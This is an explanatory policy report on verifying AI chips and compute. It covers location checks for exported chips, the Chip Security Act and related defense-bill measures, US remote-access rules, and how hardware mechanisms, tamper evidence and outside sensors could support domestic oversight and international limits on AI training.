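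Investigating failed checks could take a lot of staff. Suppose BIS monitored a million exported chips, and 1 percent of those with honest owners failed a monthly check because of repairs or network faults. Investigators would get about 10,000 false leads a month. Patterns would help them decide which leads to pursue, since a thousand chips that stop responding together at one site are far more suspicious than a thousand scattered around the world.

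### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic on-site audits. Pinging is one option, and the Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require.

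The committee's text also gave Commerce more time, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, shows by comparing it with the original:

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Set up reporting of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
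| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Require the stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027 or a stronger one until December 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, thinks this is far too slow and assumes that industry pressure caused the change. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who expects an inspection can prepare for it. Pings are easier to send at unpredictable times.

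The choice of mechanism may matter more than the deadlines. CSET also wants to let companies choose at first, but only among methods that meet its four criteria, and so far only two do. The committee's text requires "reliable verification" without listing such criteria. Commerce could conceivably accept an inventory tool that CSET considers insecure, and exporters would then comply with the law without making smuggling much harder.

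By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add the bill and two other China measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed.

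Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, identifies three bills:

- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
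- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from firms such as ASML.

House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three, and Scott's approval was the last they needed. As of December 5, 2026, none of them was law. Bloomberg had reported that the combined defense bill could come out that week.

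### Supporters and opponents

The bill has support from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, backs all three measures and wants every exported chip tagged so the government can tell which country it goes to. At the December 3 hearing, Scott said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

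The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, has objected to the proposed mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia, the largest chip designer, told him privately that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America. This is a sponsor's account of a private conversation, though Nvidia's products lend it some support.

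Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia has not given a start date. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It assesses location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

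After this, it is hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible. The committee's text also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The trade group's word "untested" is still partly justified, because Fleet Intelligence has so far run mainly for customers who wanted it, while a smuggler would be trying to defeat it.

Other critics are more worried about sales. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Nvidia has softened its public position since the smuggling scandal grew. In 2025 it lobbied to remove a similar export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill. It now says it trusts Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many.

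Chinese officials have objected on security grounds. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

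A signed reply to a ping gives nobody control over the chip, so pinging alone is not a backdoor in the usual sense. But O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that restrict their own operation in forbidden places, and regulators that deactivate diverted chips. A foreign buyer would struggle to confirm that a chip could only answer pings. American firms could lose sales because of that suspicion, even in countries that have no dispute with the United States.

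### Chips that stay where they are

A Chinese company can also rent time on a restricted chip in another country, without moving the chip. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to stop this.

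The rule applies to data centers anywhere that supply a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are on the embargo list (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An exporter who knows that chips are going to such a data center needs a license. If a data center starts serving these customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a license.

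*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limit is 12 million points of processing performance and that data centers already above it have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. If these are the points that earlier US export rules used, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier for a well-run training job, that many H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule can therefore cover clusters far too small for a frontier training run.

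BIS cannot enforce this part of the rule with location data. A chip in a Malaysian data center gives the same reply to a ping whether its user is a Malaysian bank or a company in Beijing. BIS would need to know who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing it receives. It would also need to know what the computing is used for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online retailers. The rule leaves much of this due diligence to data centers and exporters. Nvidia already requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites.

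Other mechanisms in the 2025 paper could check some of these claims. Compute accounting could measure how much work a group of chips had done. Workload classification might distinguish work on a recommender system from the training of a large language model, but neither mechanism would identify the company behind a rented account.

### Would tracking make broad controls unnecessary?

O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware-enabled mechanisms could reduce the need for expansive export controls. For example, a US government that fears smuggling through third countries might be tempted to extend its controls to them, but reliable location checks could make that unnecessary. However, O'Gara and colleagues expect that rolling back existing controls might require extremely high confidence, and that governments would still want several layers of defense.

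The November rule does what their example describes. Besides restricting remote access, it requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian company needs a license even if it can prove where its chips are. Congress is also pairing location tracking with an 18-month ban on selling the best chips to China, so tracking would add to the broad controls there.

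The claim could still be true despite this, because no US rule has yet required tracking, and officials may reasonably refuse to relax controls because of a tool that exporters use by choice. But this evidence suggests that the claim holds, at most, for controls that exist because chips might be moved. Location checks give no reason to relax a ban on direct sales to China or a limit on remote access.

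The licenses for the five countries will be a better test. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that properly vetted customers there now face a whole new layer of compliance, and that he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. BIS could encourage such installations by granting licenses faster, or waiving them, for buyers whose chips keep passing location checks.

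## What could hardware verification do for domestic oversight and treaties?

Several laws base AI developers' duties on how much compute they use to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold, as did the now-revoked Executive Order 14110.

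These laws rely on developers to report their own totals. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would cross the EU threshold in less than three days. Signed compute counts would let a regulator compare the developer's figure with one the developer could not alter. If the regulator could also check the cluster's configuration, it would know whether the developer had left any chips out of the report.

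How much hardware verification would add to domestic oversight is less clear. A domestic regulator can already demand records, question employees and impose fines, and a company that lied about a training run would need many people to keep quiet. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware-enabled mechanisms may be most valuable where legal remedies cannot be trusted. For a company that mostly obeys the law, the main gain may be more exact reporting that reveals fewer trade secrets.

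A compute count is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, especially as developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could prove that a certain model got a certain score on a safety test, but not that the test was any good. If the test missed a dangerous ability, the regulator would receive a genuine signature on a misleading result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as a separate problem: even a perfectly verified limit on operations or test scores may not address the risk that worried policy-makers.

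### The case for a verifiable treaty

Rival states have no common regulator. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which each party suspects the other of breaking the rules, fears falling behind if it complies, and so races ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem among American labs, where any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

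In a simple model of what verification could change, two states have agreed to limit AI training. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival keeps to the limit | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps to the limit | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

Racing pays better in both columns, so both states race and get 1, when they could each have had 3. Now suppose there is a probability p that the rival detects a breach in time and starts racing too. A state that cheats can expect:

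4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 when p is above one-third, so verification could be far from perfect and still deter cheating. But verification has to be better if a state expects AI to be more decisive. If an undetected breach were worth 31, perhaps because the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the other, p would have to be above 28/30, or about 93 percent.

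The model leaves out states that would rather race than see both sides stop, and better evidence would not persuade them to stop. The rest of the argument has some precedent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

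### What a limit on training would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, have proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training. To enforce such a limit, a verifier would have to check several things:

| Requirement | Mechanisms that could help | Remaining gap |
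|---|---|---|
| Every large stock of chips is declared | Location verification, with sales records and intelligence | Chips that nobody registered |
| The chips did only the work declared | Compute accounting, cluster configuration, workload classification | Work outside the monitored part of a machine |
| The models meet the agreed rules | Tests inside a TEE | Quality of the tests |
| No secrets leak | Signed summaries, TEEs | Trust in whoever made the TEE |

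Offline licensing could enforce the limit as well as check it.

Completeness is probably the hardest requirement. A ping can confirm the location of a registered chip but can't find an unregistered one. Even in a declared data center, small omissions matter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers a site with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1 percent of that capacity went unreported, it could reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. TEEs don't solve this problem by themselves, because an attestation normally covers one protected environment and doesn't show what else the same machine is running.

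### Do the calls to slow AI ask for this?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The full text, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention chips or verification. Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Some signatories were more specific. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, wanted to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

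The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, suggests claims that a verifier might check, such as that certain chips are running only finished models, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification systems, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

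Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on human evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls outside evaluators with employee-like access "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to slow down. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier.

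Embedded evaluators could assess things that chips cannot measure, such as whether staff take a safety test seriously. But it is hard to imagine China giving American evaluators free access to its laboratories, or the United States giving Chinese evaluators the same access. In his September plan, Amodei asks governments that coordinate with authoritarian states to take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The November essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. On December 7, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

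Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Their suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A compute meter cannot measure perplexity, but a verifier could do so inside a TEE, using text the developer had not seen.

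### Owners who tamper with their chips

A chip's owner can take it apart, and a state has the money and expertise to do it well. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from the January 2024 CNAS report to describe how hard an owner might try:

- In a **minimally adversarial** setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be discovered.
- In a **covertly adversarial** setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught.
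- In an **openly adversarial** setting, they will spend a great deal and do not care who finds out.

They also distinguish three levels of protection. A tamper-proof device would defeat every relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some of them. A tamper-evident device may not stop an attack, but an inspector can see quickly and cheaply that one has happened.

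An established company dealing with its own regulator will often belong in the first setting. A state that secretly breaks a treaty belongs in the second, because cheating benefits it only while the other side continues to comply. Tamper-evident chips could therefore be enough for a treaty if inspectors could visit. Other states could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

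In the third setting, a state has decided to break the agreement openly. O'Gara and colleagues think a perfect guarantee against tampering may be hard to obtain, so chips might not stop that state, but tamper evidence would still warn other states. Such evidence is enough for a device that only reports, but not for a license or a cluster cap, which fails if the owner can remove it and keep using the chips.

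The tools for attacking chips are also getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that reveal a chip's structure and ion beams that can alter it. The authors suggest defenses such as varying the designs, so that one successful attack works on only some chips, and fixing weaknesses in each new generation. They assume AI chips last about three years, so an attacker would have to keep starting again, although a state determined to cheat might keep its compromised chips for longer.

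### Chips from a rival country

Tamper protection does not help if a state distrusts the manufacturer. The makers of TEEs, such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia, create or certify the keys that identify their chips. Anyone who controls those keys could sign a false report without having the chip. All three companies are American, and Beijing has already questioned whether Nvidia's H20 has backdoors. The United States would have the same problem with attestations from Chinese chips.

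Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. Outsiders can inspect published software and check that it produces the program a machine is running, but they can rarely check a chip's design, supply chain and manufacture in the same way. Sending an auditor to the factory helps, but then everyone has to trust the auditor. O'Gara and colleagues add that the complexity of modern chips makes hidden malicious circuits harder to find.

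One partial remedy is to publish the designs of security components, as the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects do, and some of this open hardware is already in commercial products. Several parties could also share control of the keys, or a chip could derive its key from physical variations that nobody chose. Gloria Z, who wrote the assessment during a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily speak for the institute, is optimistic that businesses will pay for much of the work. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for private AI services that use TEEs, and their customers also need reasons to trust the hardware.

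Commercial demand may not take the work far enough for a treaty, however. Cloud customers mainly fear a dishonest data-center operator, but treaty partners have to consider that a government could pressure the chipmaker, and companies gain little by defending against that.

### Old chips and scattered training

Chipmakers have been selling AI chips without hardware verification mechanisms for years. If the total stock of chips doubles every year, these older chips would make up only an eighth of it three years after all new chips start including the mechanisms. But the older chips would be as capable as before, and there might still be enough of them for a frontier training run.

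Firmware updates could add the functions to only some of these chips. Baker and colleagues see more promise in devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors, because engineers could fit them to machines whose own security is poor. Neither approach works on a chip whose location is unknown, so a treaty would also need a way to find the old chips.

Developers also want to train models across several smaller clusters, possibly in different countries, and a verifier may not be able to tell which clusters are working on the same model. Monitoring would also have to cover more companies. If a compute count traveled with the data, as in the flexHEG design, a verifier could track a training run from site to site.

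The threshold determines the size of the smallest site a verifier must watch. One hundred of Gloria Z's fast chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in four months, but would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁶. Sixty-four such sites could together reach 10²⁶ in six months if they lost no efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume that dispersed training will work almost as well as training in one place, and conclude that governments would have to monitor small data centers as well as large ones. A high threshold therefore exempts small clusters only if verifiers can rule out that they are working together.

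### Surveillance and concentrated power

A system that can monitor a rival's data centers can also monitor a government's own citizens. The usual precedent is the Clipper chip, which was meant for telecommunications equipment in the 1990s and had a back door that let government agencies listen to voice messages once they had established their legal authority. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and to technical weaknesses that might give others access, and the chip was never widely used.

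O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip as a warning to their own field. A monitoring agency might abuse its access, and attackers would have a reason to break into it. Leaks could even speed up the AI race, because developers might copy each other's breakthroughs. Military chips are a particular problem because exempting them from a treaty would leave a large gap, while including them would require states to expose some of their most sensitive work.

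The authors' first answer is to monitor only the highest-risk hardware and leave gaming chips and other consumer devices alone. Another is to have the chip itself check whether a rule is being followed, so the agency never holds the underlying data. Joint licensing would prevent any one party from throttling chips on its own, and Baker and colleagues likewise suggest requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action.

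These measures would answer much of the objection to Clipper, which gave the government access to the contents of calls. Gloria Z argues that a verifier could confirm that an AI service applies its safety filters without reading anyone's conversations, and could use the same method to check that a government was not misusing AI for surveillance. Shared control is less reassuring at home than in a treaty, because three agencies of the same government might not have good reason to block each other's abuses, as Washington and Beijing would.

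### Relying less on the chip

Some of these difficulties become easier if the evidence comes from equipment that both sides have inspected. Harack and colleagues propose installing separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers. Alongside it, states would set up a mutually verified data center to run checks without revealing the data. Baker and colleagues describe a similar approach:

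1. The developer declares what its chips computed.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between the chips, or sensors record their power use.
3. A small trusted cluster analyzes the records and may repeat part of the declared work.
4. The verifier looks for discrepancies, including computing power that the declaration does not explain.

The AI chips could then come from any manufacturer, but both sides would have to trust the taps and the smaller cluster. These are easier to design for inspection than a leading AI chip, though someone would still have to supply the cluster's processors.

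Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules for data-center AI "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. In their summary, they judge such rules unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of work. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Agreements to pool resources already seem verifiable to them.

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use outside devices (network taps and analog sensors), and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. If four independent layers each had only a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have:

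1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94, or about 94 percent

That is just above what the high-stakes version of the earlier model required. The real figure would be lower if one weakness affected several layers, for instance if a government could both intimidate staff and control access to the data center.

The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They call for pilot programs and adversarial testing, and both have begun on a small scale. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms and publishes the results,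 including failures.
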